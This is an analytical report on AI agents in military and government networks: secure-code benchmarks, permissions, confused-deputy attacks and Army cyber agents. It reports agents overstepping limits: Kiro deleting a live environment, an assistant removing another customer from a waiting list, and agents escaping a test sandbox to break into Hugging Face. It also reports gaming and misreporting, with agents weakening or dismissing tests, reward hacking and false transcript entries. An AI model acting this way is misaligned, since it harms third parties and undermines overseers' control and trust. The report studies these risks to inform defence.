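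The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give an example in which the attacker's goal is to delete files. An organisation has an agent that installs security updates, with broad rights to change files on company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install an update and also to clean up the firewall logs, which record traffic into and out of a network and which investigators use to trace intruders. The agent installs the update and deletes the logs. The insider isn't part of the privileged IT group, but the agent's own permissions allow the deletion.

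This hypothetical example shows why "clean up" is a risky phrase to give an agent. An honest administrator who wants to free some space could use the same words. An agent that installs updates has no need to delete logs, so removing that right would protect them whether the request is honest or not.

### Files on the wrong network

Backups can't undo a leak. If someone saves a secret annex on an unclassified network under a harmless name, and an agent sends a summary of it to three units, deleting the annex won't remove the summary or the messages. The nightly backup may also have saved copies of all of these.

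An agent can keep information in its memory after the original file is deleted. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents invented secrets, deleting the original records and then asking for the secrets. With one small model, a single question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases, while agents that had never seen the secret never produced it. The information had survived in material that the agents derived from the records, such as summaries. The models were small and fairly old, but a larger model would not remove the weakness, because it lies in what the agent stores. Security staff who clean up after such a leak would have to search or erase the agent's memory as well as the shared drive.

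### Classification by compilation

An agent can also create a secret by combining files that are each stored in the right place. Executive Order 13526 (2009) allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something sensitive that none reveals alone, which is known as classification by compilation. The list of weak units in MeriTalk's logistics example could be such a collection.

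People have always been able to piece together secrets in this way, but it took time and they had to do it deliberately. An agent with access to hundreds of data sources can do it by accident in a routine summary. File permissions don't prevent this, because the agent is allowed to open each file. The officer who asked for the summary may then save it in the same folder without a higher marking.

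The Pentagon wants AI to help classify information. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), a small-scale deployment should start within six months. If it goes well, ACME will become the single reference for all the department's original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. It is unclear whether the software would make these decisions or mainly record them. The Pentagon did not immediately answer questions about which models it would use.

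There is a good case for trying this. An Air Force notice in August described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce such mistakes and help allies get information they need. He added that most of the information probably isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to do much harm.

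Wallin also warned that software could misclassify documents faster than people do, and that an opponent could piece together sensitive information from many declassified documents. A single reference adds to the first danger, because everyone who relies on a wrong entry will repeat the mistake. He questioned how short the pilot seemed. A small trial can show whether ACME labels individual documents well, but a secret that leaks through a combination of documents may only become apparent after thousands of releases.

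## Writing and changing software

A mistake in a program can do harm every time the program runs. Suppose the officer asks an agent to write a program that finds the current plan each morning and emails it to the three units. If the agent again confuses the date of the last save with the date of the plan, the units may get the wrong plan every day, and nobody will be looking at the folder.

### How an agent builds a program

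The agent reads the existing code and documents, then writes or edits files. It fetches packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. It runs tests and finally deploys the program, which means putting it into use on a live system.

| Step | In the officer's program | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The agent looks at an older script that emails reports | It copies a security flaw from the older script |
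| Edit | It writes code to find and send the plan | The program works, but sends an annex to a unit with no clearance for it |
| Fetch packages | It installs a package that can open the plan's file format | The package doesn't exist, or an attacker has published malware under that name |
| Test | It checks that three messages arrive | The test ignores which plan they contain, or the agent weakens the test until it passes |
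| Deploy | It sets the program running on the mail server | It replaces or deletes something that other people are using |

Human programmers make all these mistakes too. But the officer can't read code, so she will probably judge the program by whether the emails arrive.

### Code that works but is not secure

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured how much that kind of check misses. They took 150 real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit), removed the code around each one, and asked agents running six recent models to write it again from descriptions that covered what the code should do but left out security. Each vulnerability was used for three tasks of different sizes, 450 in total. The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, depending on the model. It both worked and withstood the attack in only 25.1% of tasks for the best model,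 Claude Fable 5, and 16.4% for the worst.

The researchers chose places where a security mistake had already happened, and favoured the harder ones, so their result doesn't mean that three quarters of all agent-written code is insecure. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose their tests in a similar way in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, using 186 features that human programmers had first written insecurely. An agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57% of them and secure working code for 11.8%. The original programmers would have scored zero on security, so these tests can't show whether agents are worse than people.

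The tests by Wu and colleagues show which flaws agents tend to leave in. The models did best at preventing memory errors, which usually need only a check at the right place in the code (34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure). They almost never stopped a program from revealing information it should have withheld (0.7%). The task descriptions left out who was allowed to see the data, and the agents rarely worked it out. The officer's request has the same gap, because she never mentions that one unit has no clearance for an annex.

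*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examined 37,623 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a software project can accept or reject. Five commercial agents wrote most of them and people wrote the rest. Kraishan searched the code in about a quarter of them and found at least one suspicious pattern, such as a password written into the program, in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The agents also differed a lot from one another. Within 90 days, projects reversed 6.1% of the accepted changes by OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin, another programming agent, compared with 11.5% for people.

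These results are fairly good for agents, but a pattern search can't detect when a program shows data to the wrong person, the problem on which agents did worst in the other study. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and people may have given the agents easier tasks.

### What newer models do better

The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version of the tests by Zhao and colleagues on new models. In February 2026, Claude Code running the older Sonnet 4 model produced working code in 45.3% of tasks and secure working code in 6.1%. In April, Haynes (2026) reported that Opus 4.7 was the first model to pass 20% on security. By September, Claude Code with Fable 5.1 had reached 87.2% for working code and 37.4% for secure working code (Compagna, 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*).

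The insecure share of working solutions therefore fell from about 87% to 57%. But many more solutions worked, so the number that worked and were insecure rose from 39 to 50 per hundred tasks. A user who accepts any program that works would end up with more insecure programs. The comparison is rough because Endor Labs has changed its scoring. In June, Compagna (2026) found that some security scores were too high because agents had used leaked files or recalled the published fix.

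Newer models also seem to respond better to reminders. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent exactly which type of weakness to avoid, its share of secure solutions rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. In later tests by Wu and colleagues, one general sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, with almost no loss of function. The same sentence barely helped DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such a reminder is easy to add, so it is worth including in the standing instructions of any programming agent, but even with it GPT-5.6 Sol failed more than half the tasks.

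Even the newest models copy flaws from existing code, which is a problem for armed forces with a lot of old software. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, each in two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions were secure in 91% of runs when the existing code was secure and 42% when it wasn't. The average drop across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35.4 percentage points. In a separate test, where the existing code came from unrelated web applications, the rate was on average only 3.4 points lower than with no such code.

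A warning not to copy bugs reduced the effect but didn't remove it. When asked to review the insecure code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. An agent may therefore write a flaw that it can recognize, so a separate review would be worthwhile even if the same model does it.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers get most packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, where anyone with an email address can publish. If models tend to invent the same plausible package name, an attacker can publish a package under that name and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. *PackMonitor* (2026) warns that when an agent installs such a package, the attacker's code may run in the agent's environment, where it could steal data or reach other systems.

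Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models nearly 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages mentioned did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% in 2024, so commercial models have hardly improved. The only model in the test with freely available weights had a rate of 4.8%, far below the 21.7% average for such models in 2024.

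Attackers seem to have made little use of this so far. Of 2,282 invented package names, people registered 25 within about six months, and only one is known to have carried malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. Churilov tested models without search tools, and an agent that can look up a package first may do better.

An agent that checks whether a package exists can still install the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half the package names invented by small models that run on a user's own computer already belong to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. A defence network could stop most of these mistakes by letting agents install only packages from an approved internal list. People would then have to wait for new packages to be approved, and some would look for a way around the list.

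### Tests that miss the fault

In one example from Wu and colleagues, an agent running Kimi K3 had to write a program that imports archives uploaded by users. The agent wrote its own tests, expanded them from 27 checks to 33, and fixed a bug that they revealed. The program then passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests. It placed no limits on what an uploaded file could make it load, a flaw that more tests like the agent's wouldn't have caught.

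Agents sometimes dismiss a security problem that a test has revealed. Kimi K3 repeatedly concluded that "the test is too strict" and left the code unchanged. An agent with permission to edit the tests could also change them until the program passes.

Wu and colleagues avoided this by hiding their tests and running them in a separate environment, into which they copied only the files the agent was allowed to change. They also had to rewrite many of the tests they had inherited, because some programs could pass just by containing the right comment. A defence software team could keep its final tests where the agent can't read or change them, and have someone other than the agent write the security tests.

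### The Kiro outage

A bad deployment can stop a service immediately. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, let the company's Kiro programming agent make changes to a system customers were using. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the system was down for 13 hours.

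Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them that person's permissions. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval before making such changes, but nobody required it in this case.

Amazon rejects the claim that AI caused the outage and blames "misconfigured access controls". The company told the Financial Times that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

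The two sides also disagree about an earlier incident. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two outages. Amazon first replied that user error caused both and that the second had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". In its published reply, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

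Both explanations of the December outage can be true. Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion, and an agent with better judgement would not have attempted it. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer who knows that customers are using a system will usually try a smaller repair first. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it gave no error rates for work done with or without them.

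For a defence network, permissions are still the better place to start. An administrator can check them before anything goes wrong, and they also limit human mistakes. Narrower permissions might have saved PocketOS's database. But some agents are only useful if they can change live systems, and permissions can't block only the bad changes. Peer review like Amazon's can catch those if the reviewer understands the change and has time to think about it.

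A later dispute shows how an AI tool can contribute to an outage without touching the live system. After several outages on Amazon's shopping site, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Narrower permissions for the tool would not have prevented the mistake, because it was the engineer who acted on the advice.

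### Programs that outlast their author

The officer's program will probably still be running when she moves to her next post. Her successor may not know it exists. If the unit starts keeping its plans in another folder, the program may go on emailing the last plan it found in the old one. If a technician closes her account, the emails may stop and nobody will know why.

GenAI.mil, where staff have built over 100,000 agents without having to write code, makes this situation much more likely. When Breaking Defense asked about safety, a Pentagon official pointed to the platform's IL5 authorisation and its "clear operational boundaries". Robert Malpass, the Pentagon's deputy chief digital and AI officer for intelligence, has praised the test team for its work on evaluating workflows that include AI. Neither explained who reviews an individual agent, or who maintains it and switches it off after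 its author has left.

Such tools can become essential without anybody deciding to adopt them. Suppose a clerk builds an agent to save an hour on a weekly readiness report and shares it with the office. Colleagues start to rely on it and stop updating the old checklist. Two postings later, the agent's instructions are the only record of how the unit prepares the report. Then the platform switches to a newer model, the figures change slightly, and nobody remembers what a correct report looked like. Offices have had the same problem with homemade spreadsheets for decades, but a spreadsheet formula stays the same until someone edits it.

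Some evidence suggests that a lack of discussion is not always dangerous. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined pull requests by agents that people accepted or rejected without comment, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities. However, those projects had maintainers who could reject a change, and a homemade tool in a headquarters may not.

Each shared tool could have a named owner and an expiry date, after which it stops unless someone renews it. Departing staff could then hand over their agents along with their keys and equipment. The extra work is worthwhile for a program that sends out plans or changes records, but probably not for an agent that drafts award write-ups.

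### Finding and repairing old flaws

Keeping agents away from military software also carries a risk, because old code contains flaws that people haven't had time to find. In Defense One's *Pentagon leaders love agentic AI. But it’s giving cyber criminals nation-state-like powers*, Emil Michael said the government was testing Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find vulnerabilities, in order to fix them "before adversaries get the same ability". He expects automatic patching, in which agents find and repair flaws, to spread across industry and government, but he gave no results from military code.

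The best evidence comes from civilian tests. Vals AI's *CyberBench leaderboard* (2026) measures how well models find and patch security bugs. In November the top model scored 80.36%, at an average cost of $3.66 and less than 14 minutes per test. A security engineer may need longer than that just to read the code. GPT-6 Luna scored 76.25% for 13 cents per test. At these prices, an armed force could check old programs that it would never pay a person to examine.

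Attackers can do the same with any code they get hold of. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, which is generally available, comparable to Mythos. This makes delaying repairs riskier. Repairing existing code may also make new code more secure, since the agents Sun and colleagues tested wrote far more secure code when the surrounding code was secure.

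Agents' repairs still need review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that projects accepted 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests, compared with 79.2% of people's. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi and Turzo, 2026) found that agents' changes sometimes introduce new weaknesses, though the lower acceptance rate may simply reflect reviewers' lower trust in agents. Patching also does little about an attacker who is already inside a network. Jackson Reed, the founder of the start-up Barding Defense, told Defense One that Opus 4.6 can find and fix vulnerabilities but misses an intruder moving from one computer to another. Reed has an interest in making this claim because he is developing a product to detect such attacks.

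A patch also changes a working system, so it carries the same risks as Kiro's change. If the original developers have left and the old tests cover only routine use, a repair may disable a function that a unit needs in an emergency. Testing the patch could then take much longer than writing it. Agents might do better to start by writing the missing tests, because a bad test doesn't interrupt a running system. It can, however, give people false confidence in the next patch.

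## Acting over military networks with real credentials

Before an agent can patch a server or send an officer's plan, another computer has to accept its request. That computer checks the agent's credentials, which are passwords, keys or digital tokens that prove which account a request comes from. A valid credential shows that the account has certain rights, but not whether a person, a program or a thief is using it.

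### How an agent reaches another system

When the officer's agent emails the plan to the three units, five things happen:

1. The officer logs in, and the program that runs the agent receives a token for her account.
2. The model requests a tool call to send the message.
3. The program attaches the token and passes the request to the mail server.
4. The server checks that the token is valid and that the account may send mail to those addresses.
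5. The server sends the message under the officer's name.

The server has no information about who chose the attachment, so it treats the request as if the officer had clicked "send" herself.

Letting an agent use an officer's account saves setting up a new one, but makes it harder to tell who acted. Suppose an investigator wants to know who deleted the current plan at 10:14. The deletion is logged under the officer's name, but she was in a meeting at the time. The log entry would look the same whether she told the agent to delete the plan, the agent misread her request, or somebody else used her account.

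Giving the agent a separate identity solves only part of this problem. If six officers share the agent, the log shows that the agent deleted the plan but not which officer asked it to, and the investigator needs to know both.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal agents' keys if organisations never change them, share them between agents or protect them poorly. A thief using an agent's keys is hard to spot because monitoring tools flag departures from an account's normal behaviour. If the agent routinely opens thousands of files at three in the morning, a thief who does the same won't stand out.

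### The procurement agent

An agent's privileges tend to accumulate. An officer might first let her agent read one folder. Then she adds the mail server so it can send plans, the personnel system so it can find out who is on duty, and the supply database for a report due on Friday. On Monday the agent no longer needs the supply database, but nobody has a reason to spend time removing its access.

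The guide by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners includes a hypothetical case that shows where this can lead:

1. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. It reviews these permissions only once, at the start.
2. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions without checking.
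3. An attacker takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and so gains the use of the agent's privileges.
4. With carefully worded requests, the attacker gets the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user couldn't do.
5. No alert goes off. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, which delays discovery.

Security engineers call the agent in this case a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The finance system is working correctly when it confirms that the agent is allowed to approve payments.

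The confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own access rights on behalf of someone who lacks them, can arise without an attacker. Suppose several units share an agent that can open a secret annex, and a clerk without clearance asks it to summarise everything about Thursday's move. The file server checks only the agent's access, so the agent can open the annex and include its contents in the answer to the clerk.

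Even a correct permission check can go out of date. In another of the guide's examples, a customer-support agent keeps relying on permissions from startup, so an attacker can use account functions that should require a new check each time. On a military network, someone who loses access might keep getting secret information from the agent until it restarts.

Giving the agent fewer permissions and checking its work more often would have limited the damage in the procurement case. But the organisation gave it broad access because it wanted to reduce delays, and a headquarters under time pressure will be tempted to do the same.

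### Agents on the Army's network

Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) already has agents on the Army's part of the Department of Defense Information Network, the Pentagon's worldwide networks. Its Task Force Lexington began work in April 2026 with about ten civilians and service members. In August, DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported that the team was creating agents to do jobs in cyber units, such as developer, data engineer, host analyst (who checks individual computers for signs of intrusion) and exploitation analyst. The command then had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" searching the network every day, though it is unclear how many agents that means.

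By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Agents first practise in a sandbox, where people check their work and retrain them after mistakes. Over time, the command lets them work on the live network. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* adds that each agent needs a formal job qualification before its first mission. The command has avoided the big commercial models, partly because of their cost.

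Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads ARCYBER, said in October that none of the agents "have strayed to this point", and credited a "tight framework". This is encouraging in a year when agents from several AI companies broke into other organisations' systems. But Eubank was describing his own programme, and he did not say what counts as straying or how many tasks the agents had completed.

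Without that number, it is hard to tell how much the clean record means. An agent that strays on 0.3% of tasks would have only about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 independent tasks without an incident (0.997^1000). A thousand clean tasks would therefore be fairly good evidence that the agent strays on less than 0.3% of tasks, but not that it strays on less than 0.01%.

The agents also worked under strict limits while compiling this record. Eubank wants to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", and each reduction will allow mistakes that were impossible before. Retraining an agent makes its past record weaker evidence too, because the agent may behave differently afterwards.

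The command hasn't settled which actions agents may eventually take without a person's approval. The Vanguard USA quotes Eubank as asking, "are we as humans ready to let the agent actually take action?" To keep people involved, every team of agents checks in with a human team daily, according to MeriTalk. A daily check may be enough for an agent that looks for intruders and reports what it finds, but if the agent could disconnect a computer, the check might come many hours too late to prevent a mistake.

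### Project Griffin

Project Griffin is the Army's attempt to let agents respond to attacks as well as detect them. It grew out of an April 2026 exercise at the Pentagon, described in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Fourteen technology executives discussed an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific, in which an opponent used AI to attack Army networks faster than people could respond. The Army later received 108 proposals for Griffin. It chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*.

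The system will take in data from the Army's network sensors and carry out seven kinds of response, from temporarily blocking some traffic to patching vulnerabilities. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists the controls that the Army asked for:

- Administrators can set how confident the system must be before each level of response.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.
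- An undo function reverses commands that the agents have triggered.
- An audit trail records every action.

These requirements are sensible but leave gaps. The kill switch can't stop an action that has already gone through. The undo function can reconnect a unit, but the unit will already have spent minutes cut off.

Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worries that the agents themselves may be vulnerable. If they are, he said, attackers can go after them and the Army is worse off than before. An agent that can change settings on many computers would be a far more valuable confused deputy to an attacker than one that approves purchases.

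It is also unclear how much freedom Griffin will have. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the Association of the United States Army's conference in October that responses would stay within limits set by a human operator, according to MeriTalk. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that in August he said agents might one day respond autonomously and acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

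### What a 90% detection rate leaves out

An automatic response can be no more reliable than the alarm that triggers it. The Army already has a tool, Panoptic Junction, that analyzes a system's design and known current threats, then directs monitoring to the weakest points. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* reports that the prototype detected malicious activity with 87% success. In October 2026, Pugh put the rate at roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA.

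If this figure is the share of malicious activity that the tool detects, it doesn't measure how often the tool flags harmless activity. Of the 1,000,000 events a day on a hypothetical network, 100 are malicious, and the tool detects 90 of them. The value of an alarm then depends on the share of harmless events that the tool wrongly flags.

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
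|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 100 | 90 | 47% |

If a network records a million harmless events and 100 attacks, a tool that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about eleven out of twelve of its alarms would be false. Even if the tool caught all 100 attacks, the share of real alarms would only rise from 8% to 9%. Administrators could raise the threshold for an alarm, which would reduce false alarms but also miss more attacks.

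The officials who quoted the detection rate did not give a false-alarm rate. Lieutenant General Maria Barrett, Eubank's predecessor, told DefenseScoop in 2025 that the tool's 12-month pilot aimed in part to reduce false positives, so the rate was probably high enough to be a nuisance. DefenseScoop reports that the developers wanted to catch intruders who use a system's own legitimate tools. This is difficult because such intruders can look a lot like administrators at work.

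Barrett also said that any attacks the prototype missed either failed or could be considered benign. If some were benign, they arguably should not count as missed attacks, and the true detection rate might be higher than 87%. The failed attacks are more worrying, because an intruder who fails once may try again.

A false alarm from a tool that only reports wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. But an agent that acted on every alarm in the middle row of the table would take about a thousand wrong actions a day.

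### Isolating a computer during an operation

Suppose an agent is monitoring a server that relays orders and position reports to an infantry company. At 02:10 the server begins sending large amounts of data to an unfamiliar address. The agent checks the login records and finds a session on an administrator's account that had been unused for months. It concludes that an intruder has probably taken over the server.

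The agent uses its credential to send a management system a request to isolate the server, which means cutting it off from the rest of the network. The system confirms that the agent's account has permission to isolate computers and carries out the request. The company, which is under fire, loses contact with its headquarters.

The agent may be right. An intruder who knows the company's position could get soldiers killed, and isolating the server might prevent that. But the agent's data could look almost identical if a technician had logged in with an old account that nobody had closed and was moving traffic from a failing main link to a backup.

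Let p be the probability that an intruder has taken over the server, L the harm if an intruder stays connected, and C the harm from losing the server. Isolating the server causes harm C whether or not there is an intruder. If isolation works, it prevents an expected harm of p × L, so it is worthwhile if p × L > C, or p > C/L.

For a server that only handles office printing, C might be 1 and L might be 20, so the agent should isolate it whenever p is above 5%. For the relay during a firefight, C might be 50 and L might be 60, so p would have to be above 83%. If C is greater than L, the agent should leave the server connected even if it is certain there is an intruder.

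One confidence threshold for the whole network would therefore be wrong for many of its computers. A server's right threshold also changes over time, as the relay matters much less once the company is back at base. The agent can't reliably tell from network traffic which servers matter, so the operations staff would have to keep telling it, probably when the staff are busiest. The agent's stated confidence may also be far from p. Even a well-chosen threshold will fail if the agent reports 90% confidence in alarms of which only one in twelve is real.

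Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who leads both DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, says he can't accept an agent making a change he doesn't understand and "severing communications while we've got troops in contact" (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). He suggests testing such changes first on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.

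Waiting for a person may give an intruder time to reach other computers. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), Army officials say they want their new command-and-control platform to isolate suspicious software before it spreads. *Towards Centralized Orchestration of Cyber Protection Condition (CPCON)* (2025) describes a research system that isolates compromised parts of a military network under human oversight, and reports better speed and accuracy in emulated attacks. But nobody relies on the computers that the system disconnects in an emulation, so the results are little evidence of how much disruption it would cause on a real network.

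In many cases the agent could take the less drastic step of blocking only the unfamiliar address and waking the duty officer. This would interrupt the suspected theft without cutting off the company. It would fail if the intruder had another way out, but that mistake would usually do much less harm than isolating the relay. Small, temporary blocks therefore seem a good place to start if the Army wants agents to act on their own.

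### Networks after decades of deferred maintenance

The poor condition of the networks makes these decisions harder. Stanton says the military has put off maintaining its systems for three decades, and that cyber operators can no longer safely delay patches and upgrades. He says AI now lets attackers combine flaws that each seem minor, and that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities, which attackers can exploit before a fix is available, has grown tenfold. Mixed networks, old systems and uneven modernisation were also identified as sources of vulnerabilities in the Army's April exercise.

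Outdated inventories, old software and forgotten accounts strengthen the case for defensive agents, because people can't watch so many weak points. They also give the agents worse information. If the inventory still lists an active relay as a spare, the agent will treat isolating it as almost harmless. Old software may behave in unusual ways that set off false alarms. Forgotten accounts give intruders a way in and can also make an honest technician look like an intruder.

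Stanton and Pugh both want more automation, but they stress different risks. Stanton says "static defenses will not work" against AI, yet he won't allow an agent on his network if its operators don't know what it is doing. According to MeriTalk, Pugh told the October conference that the Army can't shy away from the technology "because of potential fears".

Stanton's condition is reasonable for any agent that can disconnect computers. But waiting for a fully modernised network before using agents at all would be a mistake. An agent could begin by comparing the inventory with what is actually connected, which requires only read access. Its mistakes would do little harm as long as a person confirmed each correction, and a better inventory would make later automatic responses safer.

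### Agents for attacking other networks

ARCYBER also wants agents that can attack. In October 2026 The Intercept revealed a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, whose stated purpose is to identify and neutralise threats or targets, mainly on opponents' networks. The programme's web page says the agent "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*.

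The programme is at an early stage. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* describes it as prototyping and assessing proposals from industry. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE*, which relies on a Gizmodo report, says the Army reviewed 65 proposals and picked one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. There is no public evidence of a working tool.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, objects that the agent might damage civilian networks on its way to a target. He asks whether it would take down an American water utility if an opponent had been operating from inside it. William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, doubts that current AI has enough judgement. He says the military trusts a 19-year-old marine with a loaded weapon partly because the marine knows enough about the world to recognise when not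 to use it. ARCYBER did not respond to The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent unintended damage.

The case for oversight is stronger on networks the Army doesn't control than on its own, though the Army might object that an agent that has to wait for permission will be too slow against automated defences. Griffin's kill switch and undo function are feasible because the Army controls the computers the agents act on. If an agent damages a water utility's computers, the Army can't simply reverse the command, and it may not even know about the damage.

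## Actions outside the assigned task

An agent can damage somebody else's system even if nobody has ordered or induced it to attack. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate warned of this using a small case in which a user wanted an AI assistant to book gym classes. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant altered the booking system so it could reserve classes outside the permitted period, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

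An officer at a headquarters might ask an agent to book her a seat on Thursday's transport flight. The agent could make room for her by removing a sergeant from another unit, and she might never find out.

### Why an agent oversteps

The first cause of actions outside the assigned task is a request that specifies a result but leaves out the limits. People leave out most limits because a human assistant already knows them, such as not to cancel a stranger's booking.

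Training can make this worse. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the program checks only whether the user got a place, removing a stranger scores as well as booking normally. When the class is full, only removing someone scores. The Directorate calls this specification gaming, which means the agent takes a shortcut that technically achieves the objective but conflicts with what the user intended. AI developers often call it reward hacking.

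Occasional checks may not prevent it. Suppose an agent facing a full class can either stop and report the problem, which scores s, or take the shortcut, which scores 1 if the program misses it and −k if the program catches it. If the program catches a share d of shortcuts, their average score is (1 − d) − kd, so training favours stopping only if s > 1 − d(1 + k). With no credit for stopping and no penalty for being caught (s = 0 and k = 0), the shortcut has the higher average unless the program catches every one. If stopping scores 0.2 and a caught shortcut scores −1, training favours stopping once the program catches more than 40% of shortcuts.

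An agent may also treat a restriction as part of the problem it has to solve. A locked folder and a misspelled file name both produce an error, and trying another way is usually a sensible response. Users like this persistence, but it is dangerous when the obstacle is deliberate.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest known case began during a July 2026 test in which OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could attack software. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company did not intend to release.

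The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. The investigators found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently connected to tests of this kind, and found no access to other customer content. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

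OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been working in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of these on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

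The agents also influenced one another's judgement. OpenAI describes one that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems and noted that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents declined to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

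Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. Before the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed, but expected the scoring program to check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

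OpenAI says a primary driver of the attack was the agents' search for solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. METR's researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated also contained small false entries that the agents had made.

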